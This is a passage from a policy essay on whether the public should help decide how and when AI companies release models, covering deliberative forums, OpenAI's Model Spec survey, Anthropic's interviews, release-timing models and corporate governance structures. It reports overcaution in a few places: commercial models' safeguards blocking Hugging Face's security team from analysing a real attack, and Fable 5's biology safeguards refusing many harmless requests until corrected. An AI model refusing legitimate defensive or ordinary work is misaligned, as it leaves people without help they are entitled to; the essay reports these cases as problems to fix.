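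In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum where 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Participants answered a survey, read briefing material, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts, then took the survey again. A separate group answered the surveys without deliberating, so researchers could measure how much the discussion changed people's views. Most participants accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or behave like humans, as long as users know about it. At a second forum on generative AI in 2024, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed similar questions about AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Meta said it would use the results to inform its work but didn't promise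 to follow them, which makes it difficult to say what they changed.

In November 2025 the Stanford lab held a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, with participants in the United States and India. People were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than with agents handling their health or money. A shared forum makes it harder for any one company to shape the questions around its own product. Although the sponsors chose to ask how agents should behave, the format would also suit release decisions, because a company that agreed to wait would worry less if its rivals had heard the same advice.

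### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 survey is the best-documented case of a company changing its rules in response to public disagreement. The rules were in the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had already revised the document that February in response to outside feedback, and it ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people around that time. In August, OpenAI reported a fuller exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025).

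About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, took part in the OpenAI study described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. They also rated a list of things that a response might do and could add their own. In one example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype.

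To find out where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model follow the document to rank the same responses that participants had ranked. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model could have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec, because it had already learned from data about human preferences. The 80% figure may therefore overstate support for the document.

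OpenAI then drafted changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the wording that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read explanations from a million people.

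OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that participants hadn't seen. OpenAI distinguished clarifications of existing principles from changes to them. It said it was less likely to accept a change to the rules with the highest authority, which users and developers can't override. Participants didn't vote on the final proposals or see them before OpenAI decided.

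OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one of the adopted changes. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text allows political content written for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Both versions forbid manipulating a particular person or group by exploiting their characteristics. The new wording is clearer, but it doesn't seem to change the principle much.

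OpenAI turned down or postponed two more substantial requests. Many participants wanted chatbots to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it wanted to allow this, but postponed the change to do more work on safeguards. In October Sam Altman announced that verified adults would get the feature in December, but OpenAI then postponed the launch again. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of the two requests and notes that the company kept the authority to decide.

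OpenAI published the revised Model Spec on 12 September. The company's *Model Release Notes* credit the survey with "several other improvements" in the second half of one item, well below new principles for AI agents and a reorganisation of which rules take priority.

OpenAI was probably right to overrule the participants on tailored political content. Someone ranking a single response can't see what would happen if a model wrote ten million of them, each aimed at a different voter. But OpenAI chose to have people judge responses one at a time, without discussing wider consequences. In a forum like Meta's, experts could have explained the danger, and participants might have changed their minds or proposed a safeguard. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its data and explaining its refusals, so that outsiders can argue with its choices. In both cases where it overruled participants, they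 wanted fewer restrictions than the company did, which suggests that public participation won't necessarily make AI companies more cautious.

In a later study, Hitzig and colleagues tested how well participants' written criteria predicted people's preferences among new responses. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had been in the original survey. The criteria predicted individual preferences only weakly. When one of two responses fitted the criteria better, a typical participant preferred it a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria predicted the group's average ranking fairly well, at about 75%. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each request, with at most four criteria that don't conflict, and warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. A company could find it convenient to use such lists, like the simulated participants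 some researchers have proposed, instead of asking people again.

### Anthropic's interviews and national survey

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to be interviewed by Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published the following March, reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part in 70 languages. Claude asked each person a fixed set of questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and followed up on their answers. Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, which staff then reviewed.

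The largest group of Claude users interviewed, about 19%, most wanted AI to help them do better work. Others wanted it to help them change their lives, manage everyday tasks or have more free time. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and losing human control over decisions (22%). About 15% raised gaps in how AI is governed, compared with 18% in North America. Overall, 67% were positive about AI. Anthropic cautions that these were active users who had already found Claude worthwhile, and that the interview asked about hopes before fears.

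A company can learn from interviews like these about problems it hadn't thought to ask about. One person said that Claude had become an emotional affair, because they told it things they couldn't tell their partner. A lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them without it. But people who describe their hopes aren't telling a company what to do, so it can claim almost any product as a response to those hopes. Anthropic said the interviews informed how it builds Claude, and most of what it announced next was more research, including a study of how Claude affects users' wellbeing over time.

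At about the same time, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who didn't use AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts. When asked to pick the three things that would do most to make AI benefit humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Fewer chose independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing development for safety (27%).

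Anthropic published these results on 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, and commented that AI companies alone should not set the direction AI takes. The survey was conducted the previous autumn, so it couldn't have covered that launch, but it found that most Americans didn't trust companies like Anthropic to make such decisions. Anthropic used this finding to support its proposals for government regulation and didn't announce any change to how it makes release decisions.

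### How close the exercises came to release decisions

None of these exercises gave outsiders influence over whether, when or to whom a company released a model. They did address the terms of release, which include what a chatbot will refuse. The question about erotica came closest to the issue of who gets access, because it concerned an adults-only feature, but OpenAI kept control of the timing. The exercises reached L1 at most on the Democracy Levels, the scale of how much power an organisation hands over.

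In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, one participant raised access without being asked, proposing that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record" and that developers should limit illegal uses. CIP rejected the statement in moderation. It was unusable as a training principle because constitutional AI can only teach a model to prefer one response to another and can't establish who is asking. Other participants might have voted down such a harsh proposal, but they couldn't vote on it because the organisers had decided in advance to collect only statements they could put into a constitution.

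OpenAI divides its rules similarly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec covers how models behave, while the Preparedness Framework covers the risks of OpenAI's most capable models and the safeguards they require. Public feedback is one of several inputs to the Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses the safeguards and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to deploy the model. A survey about the Model Spec, however good, would therefore not feed directly into a launch decision.

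The public's clearest effect on a release decision came outside these exercises, in August 2025, when protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. OpenAI has since given longer notice of some withdrawals. It announced GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT 15 days ahead, but in May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. OpenAI didn't explain the difference in its release notes, so it is unclear whether the protests influenced it.

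### Why companies ask about behaviour

Companies have good practical reasons to start with behaviour. CIP chose to work on Anthropic's constitution because written principles gave the public a direct way to steer a model. Anyone can read two responses and say which is better, and a company can show those responses without revealing trade secrets or dangerous information. If a rule turns out badly, the company can rewrite it in the next update. OpenAI adds that greater intelligence won't determine which trade-offs between values a model should make, so people will still need to debate the rules however capable models become.

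That last argument applies at least as well to the trade-offs in release decisions. The practical advantages mostly make it easier to ask the public about a model's behaviour, but putting the answers into effect can be hard. Early versions of Anthropic's 2023 models replied to "hey" by apologising for their harmful previous responses, and the researchers doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. By contrast, if a panel said that hospitals must have 90 days to install a software fix before a model's launch, the company could carry out the decision by setting the launch date accordingly.

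Staff who want to involve the public also face obstacles inside their companies. Lara Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts for *Going public* (2023). The interviewees generally thought participation would help make AI benefit society, but it was expensive, and staff worked on it in separate teams with little contact. Staff worried about exploiting participants, and companies had no incentive to be open about what they did. It was also hard to know whom to involve in a general-purpose system, since anybody might use it. As a result, companies involved the public in a piecemeal way and gave participants no power to decide.

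Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each obstacle was, and some obstacles have shrunk since then. AI has made it much cheaper to consult large numbers of people, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of their methods. The problem of scattered teams is harder to solve, and a handful of specialists still do much of this work. For example, Saffron Huang co-founded CIP, helped lead the 2023 constitution exercise there, and later led the 81,000 interviews at Anthropic. Researchers like her can design a good exercise and publish what people said, but they can't promise participants anything about a launch unless the executives who control it have agreed beforehand to listen.

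## Speed, secrecy and expertise as objections

Executives could object that sharing a launch decision with the public would take too long, expose secrets, put technical questions to people who can't answer them, and help rivals. These practical objections count heavily against convening laypeople for every release, but much less against letting them set rules beforehand and review the results.

### Speed

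AI companies can release models faster than most assemblies can finish. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), and Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks later, at the start of September. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, only about three weeks after Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By comparison, the French climate convention took seven sessions over several months, according to Ter-Minassian's *Democratizing AI Governance* (2025). Snohomish County's assembly met on only three weekends, but its organisers first had to recruit members and find speakers. A company that began this work after testing a model would have to hold the model back for months or launch it before the assembly reported.

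But successive launches often raise the same question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards, one for the general public and one for selected users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic had made a similar arrangement in June. If an assembly had started then to consider who should get the less restricted version, its conclusions would still have been useful in September.

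The pace of releases is partly the company's choice. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive called for slower progress in AI, and a company that favours slowing down can't easily use its own schedule as a reason to limit consultation. But some decisions can't wait. Ter-Minassian gives the example of COVID-19 lockdowns, where epidemiologists' advice took precedence over public opinion. Similarly, a company that finds attackers using its model needs to act within hours.

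### Secrecy

Laypeople can't judge a release without knowing roughly what the model can do, and some of that information would help attackers or competitors. A company can usually leave out the dangerous part. In April, Anthropic could announce that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system, because that fact alone doesn't help anyone exploit one. This doesn't always work. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld even the names of the cryptographic algorithms in which they had found weaknesses.

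A company may also keep a model secret. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected a public release. These proportions are rough, since 157 other researchers did not accept the invitation. If companies do keep such models internal, laypeople whom they consult only before public launches might never hear about the most powerful models. A rule that a panel must meet whenever a model reaches a certain capability would cover internal deployment too, if someone outside the company could check the model's capabilities.

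### Expertise

Ter-Minassian presents the case for expert control partly through the French physicist Étienne Klein, who argues that evidence, not majority agreement, establishes scientific truth. Klein also thinks the public often fails to see that uncertainty and dispute are a normal part of science. His argument is a good reason not to hold a vote on whether a safeguard works, but no experiment can show how much harm is acceptable. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues similarly argue in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* that when companies promise AI for the "social good", somebody has to decide what counts as good and weigh people's competing ideas of it.

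*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) raises a harder problem for people who defend participation on the grounds that it improves decisions. They have to show that it would do so, and that experts couldn't get the same benefits another way, such as by interviewing hospital staff. The evidence from medicine doesn't meet this standard, since most of it concerns recruitment to clinical trials. It seems safer to argue that people exposed to a risk have a right to help limit it, even if their involvement doesn't improve the decision. *The Right to AI* (2025) proposes this kind of role for the public in setting objectives, constraints and acceptable risks.

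### Competition

A company that delays a release may lose customers and investors. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and that "holding a model back is expensive". Financial pressure to release came up in ten of the 25 interviews.

Lost revenue alone is a weak reason to expose outsiders to danger. The objection is much stronger if customers move to a less careful rival, because the public then bears the risk anyway, with worse safeguards. But the same argument applies to every costly precaution, including a company's own safety tests, and few people conclude that companies should skip those. Competition does limit what a panel at one company can achieve, so rivals would need to accept similar rules through an agreement or a law.

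Competition can also lead a company to hold a model back. In 12 of the interviews, participants thought companies would keep research-capable models to themselves to stay ahead. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing some decisions would harm companies much less than a rushed response to new regulation, an antitrust break-up or a loss of public trust. That comparison depends on how likely a company thinks those outcomes are, and a company in the lead may prefer to risk them.

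### Himmelreich's case against participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) objects more generally to involving more people more deeply in decisions about AI. He argues that such participation doesn't answer any demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, and uses so many resources that it leads to injustice. He also thinks that it creates moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic.

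His points about legitimacy and duplication seem weaker for the 2026 releases than for AI in general. A company can sell a spelling checker without asking the public, but Fable 5 exposed people to risks they had not accepted and could not avoid, so they had reason to ask what entitled Anthropic to impose them. Existing institutions didn't answer that question, since the US government was improvising its role and no statute set an acceptable level of risk for a launch. If a regulator answered that question well, a company's panel might indeed be redundant.

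The objection about resources is much stronger against assemblies for individual releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each launch four models a year, and that 40 people spend 40 hours on each launch. That would take 32,000 hours a year, and people with two jobs or young children would find it hardest to take part. A panel that studies one product can also be morally short-sighted, as Himmelreich fears. Members who spend three weekends studying attacks on hospitals could easily overlook people who would lose their jobs.

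Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but consider eight common arguments against it to be misconceptions. Himmelreich's alternative could also involve laypeople, because a more democratic regulator could ask a citizens' panel to help set its standards.

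### Public rules, expert application

The main reply to the practical objections is that the public should set rules in advance and experts should apply them. An invented example shows how this might work. Experts estimate that a general release would bring benefits of 100 and harms of 60, and that a restricted release would bring benefits of 50 and harms of 15. Let *w* be the weight of a unit of harm relative to a unit of benefit. General release is better if

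100 − 60*w* > 50 − 15*w*,

which is true when *w* is below 50/45, or about 1.11. If harms and benefits count equally, general release wins by 40 to 35. If harm counts 1.5 times as much, perhaps because it falls on people who never agreed to it, restricted release wins by 27.5 to 10. Above a weight of about 3.33, even a restricted release does more harm than good. The experts supply the estimates, but the weight is a value judgement, so laypeople can reasonably choose it.

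However, choosing the weight gives them only limited control, because the result also depends on the company's estimate of the harm. Suppose a panel sets the weight at 1.5 and the company wants a general release. If the company's experts lower their estimate of the harm from 60 to 48, general release wins by 28 to 27.5. They might do this in good faith, because such estimates are always rough. This is another reason to prefer conditions that outsiders can check, such as the 90 days for hospitals.

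### Value judgements in two release models

Two 2026 papers use mathematical models to compare ways of releasing a dangerous AI model. Both comparisons depend on choices that evidence alone can't settle.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that gives its newest model to defenders some weeks before everyone else, including attackers. A defender has to find a software flaw, write, test and ship a fix, then wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published fix. Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on which AI model the person has. The estimates for Mythos Preview imply that a defender would take about ten weeks on average to ship a fix, and an attacker with the same model about seven weeks to produce an exploit without a published fix to work from. An attacker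 with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, would take nearly 12 weeks.

The company then chooses the head start that gives defenders the best result after subtracting the cost of delay. In the main case this was 24 weeks, and attacks were about a fifth less frequent than with an immediate general release. When Landolt and colleagues varied the capability estimates, some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on the pair of models. The best length is much less certain, since it was 12 weeks with one software flaw and 24 with two. The success rates came from five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1.

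The value judgement is easiest to see in the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 a week, compared with 1 for each week of attack on a completely unpatched flaw, so twenty weeks of delay count as much as one week of such an attack. They had no public data on this cost, so they tried a range of values. It covers only the company's own cost, not what a scientist or patient loses by waiting. They acknowledge that the company's preferred head start can be shorter than would be best for society.

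Anthropic launched Fable 5 only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 had cybersecurity safeguards, which this model doesn't include. If a dangerous model justified a 24-week wait, there would be time for a short assembly.

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a substitute. A foreign intelligence agency might steal or buy a similar model long before a small hospital could get one. The paper compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions. In its illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers get a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. The best policy is to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. It scores −1.067, only slightly better than the −1.112 for publishing the weights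 with safeguards immediately.

This ranking depends on several value judgements, including how bad a catastrophe would be and a discount rate that counts harm a year from now as about 70% as bad as the same harm today. Open weights also carry a penalty because nobody can recall them. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs and found controlled access best in 18.3% of them. This share fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. Commey warns that these figures aren't probabilities, but an analyst could still make controlled access look like a fringe option or a leading one by choosing the ranges.

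A lay panel could help make these judgements, but few people could say whether the penalty for open weights should be 0.38 or 0.52. Experts would have to turn that choice into a question about real consequences, such as how long members would delay a useful research tool to avoid a permanent risk.

Commey's analysis also shows how a sensible-sounding rule can fail. If defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and attackers get a substitute in three months, a one-year head start gives a defender only an 11% chance of being protected first. A panel that demanded a 90-day head start for hospitals might achieve very little if the hospitals were slow to install the fixes. It could instead require that a certain share of hospitals have installed them, and reconsider the rule if attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere.

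### Standing panels with confidential access

For decisions that depend on secret information, a company could use a standing panel of people chosen by lot, trained and bound to confidentiality for a fixed term. The panel could meet as soon as a model was ready. Ter-Minassian cites the Boule of ancient Athens, a council of 500 citizens chosen by lot each year, which met daily and consulted experts. The Boule shows that ordinary citizens can handle complicated public business for long periods, but it excluded women and slaves, and its members weren't guarding a company's trade secrets.

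American federal grand juries are a closer precedent for confidentiality. Between 16 and 23 citizens hear evidence in secret, often for up to 18 months, and decide whether to charge people with crimes. But they hear mainly from the prosecutor and have nearly always approved the charges. A panel that heard only from a company's staff might approve launches just as readily.

No AI developer appears to have given randomly chosen citizens this kind of access. A panel would need its own technical adviser. Security vetting could exclude foreigners or critics of the company. Long service could make members too sympathetic to the staff they see every month, though short, overlapping terms would help. The public would also have to trust members who couldn't fully explain their reasons, as it already has to with the company's experts, but panel members would have no financial stake in the launch.

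### Simulated participants

AI agents might let a company consult many more people without showing them anything secret. For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, built agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans divided budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Fairness ratings didn't differ significantly between the first two methods. But nobody discussed the budget with other people, so the results don't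 show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly.

In nearly 6,000 discussions with simulated people, an agent's influence depended on more than the views it represented. Agents moved the result further when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. Agents running on Claude had more influence than those running on four other models. In another 1,000 discussions, agents wrote a policy in words instead of dividing a budget, and every group agreed at the earliest opportunity. People disagree strongly about AI releases, so such quick agreement may mean the agents failed to represent those disagreements.

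Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss private information that companies can't share with the public, or technical subjects that people would need training to follow. They tested neither. If an agent saw secret test results, the person it represented couldn't check whether it had interpreted them as she would. She also couldn't reconsider her views, which matters because people who joined the discussion themselves changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points. The company might also run the agents that judge its launch. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) concludes that AI tools can't be expected to replace people in deliberation. Agents could more safely collect concerns from thousands of people for a human panel to consider.

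### Review after release

Convening a new assembly would be too slow and expensive for most individual releases, and secrecy rules out an open assembly for a few. The need for expertise is a good reason to have experts rather than laypeople decide whether a test is sound. An assembly could still set general rules every year or two, although competition may stop a single company from following them for long. But rules can't anticipate every capability, and experts may apply them badly, so laypeople also need a chance to review release decisions afterward.

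In July 2026, for example, an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Commey recounts that the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the team ran itself. A review panel that heard about this could ask developers to give verified emergency responders wider access to their models.

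Anthropic made a similar correction when it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to block far fewer harmless requests, according to its page on *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers can correct much less after publishing open weights, so the expense of a standing panel is easiest to justify before that kind of release.

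## What could bind a company to a public decision

A standing panel or a rule set in advance is useful only if the company obeys it, and a company that adopted either one voluntarily can abandon it later. To bind itself, the company would have to give someone else the power to enforce the decision. Most existing and proposed arrangements give that power to experts, founders or officials.

### Promises a company can withdraw

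In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors didn't. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also thought a single company probably couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that would keep out a determined government. Tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had been slow to act.

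The argument about rivals is serious, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. A pledge to pause does little good if it lapses once pausing hurts the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators on its premises but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company that promised to obey a citizens' panel would have the same argument for breaking its promise as soon as the panel delayed a launch and a rival went ahead.

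Company law doesn't help the panel much, because directors ordinarily owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, which was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. But the sale of a company is a special case, and courts rarely second-guess directors about something like a launch date. Directors could therefore usually keep a promise to a panel without breaking the law, but the panel would have no way to make them keep it.

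### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this status requires Anthropic to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is developing AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity".

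The affected public can't enforce the second item, though it sounds a lot like a duty to them. Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over the balancing, so a hospital patient with no shares has no claim. In a listed company, stockholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A campaign group could buy that many, but it would probably lose the suit, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Anthropic has acknowledged that the status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

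Public benefit status lets directors put safety ahead of profit in some decisions and leaves them to decide when. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to make up for this lack of accountability. The Trust holds a special share that carries no claim on profits but elects four of the company's seven directors. It kept this right when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The seven co-founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will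 not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

This protects Anthropic from investors who might want a faster launch, but it doesn't give the public that influence. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid a fight with its management, although Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he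 was too close to the company while he was a trustee.

The Trust's majority on the board is also conditional. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat and let Anthropic's employees fill it by vote. The same applies if the Trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. The founders and the Trust each elect three other directors, so the designated seat determines which of them has a majority. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The possible vote gives employees a formal role in choosing a director, which nobody in the affected public has.

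To stop a release, the trustees would have to act through the board. Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), although the Swiss magazine article *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees would first need to hear of the plan in time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the company must warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but the trust agreement was not public in October. They would then have to persuade or replace their directors, and the resulting majority would have to overrule the chief executive. This process could change how Anthropic behaves over several years, but it may be too slow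 to stop a launch that is a week away.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a nearly pure example of the trustee model, because experts choose other experts to look after everyone else's interests. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve a goal instead of benefiting particular people. It therefore has no beneficiaries in the usual legal sense. If the trustees did nothing while Anthropic launched a dangerous model, a patient harmed by the model would have no standing as a beneficiary to complain.

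Still, the Trust shows that a company can write a non-investor's powers into its charter, and a company could do the same for a lay body. In 2025 the US government approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel on a similar condition, that the government receive a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. An AI developer could issue a share whose only right was to delay a release, and give it to a panel chosen by lot. To abolish the share, the directors would have to propose amending the charter and then win a shareholder vote. At Anthropic the founders control that vote, so the charter would also have to require the panel's consent to any amendment.

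### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has more direct control than Anthropic's Trust. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and it owned 26% of that company after a restructuring in October 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's chief executive decides on releases by default, so the committee must intervene to stop one. Anthropic's prospectus seems to have no equivalent. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

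The Foundation is also a trustee arrangement, since the public doesn't elect its directors and many of them also sit on the commercial board. But its committee has a little more outside support, because OpenAI confirmed the committee's power in a written agreement with California's attorney general, an elected official who also oversees charities. That agreement would be harder for OpenAI to drop than the pledge to pause was for Anthropic, though Californians can't make the attorney general act on any particular release.

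Formal power to make a decision may also not be enough to enforce it. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired Sam Altman, and nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The reasons for the firing remain in dispute, and an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board halted a launch, but it shows that staff and investors can reverse a decision that a board had the legal right to make. A lay panel with a veto would face the same risk of reversal if its vetoes lowered the value of employees' shares.

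### The accord and the industry authority

Companies have also begun to make rules together. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes it as a voluntary agreement to self-regulate, which its signatories called "morally binding". It appears to let the companies meet regularly to agree on safety standards, something they had feared might break antitrust law. But it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release, and Austin mentions no role for laypeople. The companies may not feel free to agree on a delay, because a few weeks earlier President Trump had threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development.

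OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. If its members had to follow its standards, the authority could answer the objection that a cautious company loses customers to its rivals. The companies say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and the AI authority would have no such overseer. FINRA can also bar a broker from the industry, whereas a developer could presumably leave the AI authority if it disliked a verdict.

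The companies could also copy FINRA's board, which has more "public" governors than industry ones. The public governors only have to be free of business ties to brokers, and they tend to be academics, former officials or executives from other industries. A similar board would make the AI authority more independent, but patients and nurses would still have no part in it unless it reserved seats for them.

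Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to place evaluators inside their companies. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a company was keeping a panel's conditions or had quietly put a more capable model to work internally, but whether she could stop it would depend on her authority. A federal meat inspector can halt a slaughter line because the plant can't legally sell meat without inspection. An evaluator whom the company invited in can only report what she finds, and the company could ask her to leave.

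The companies disagree about whether the government should have that kind of power. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five of them. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a model if it posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Microsoft proposed licences for deploying such models in 2023. OpenAI would strengthen an existing federal testing centre but doesn't address whether the centre should be able to halt releases. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead. The main proposals summarised in the paper leave these decisions to companies, officials or professional assessors.

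### State laws and federal bills

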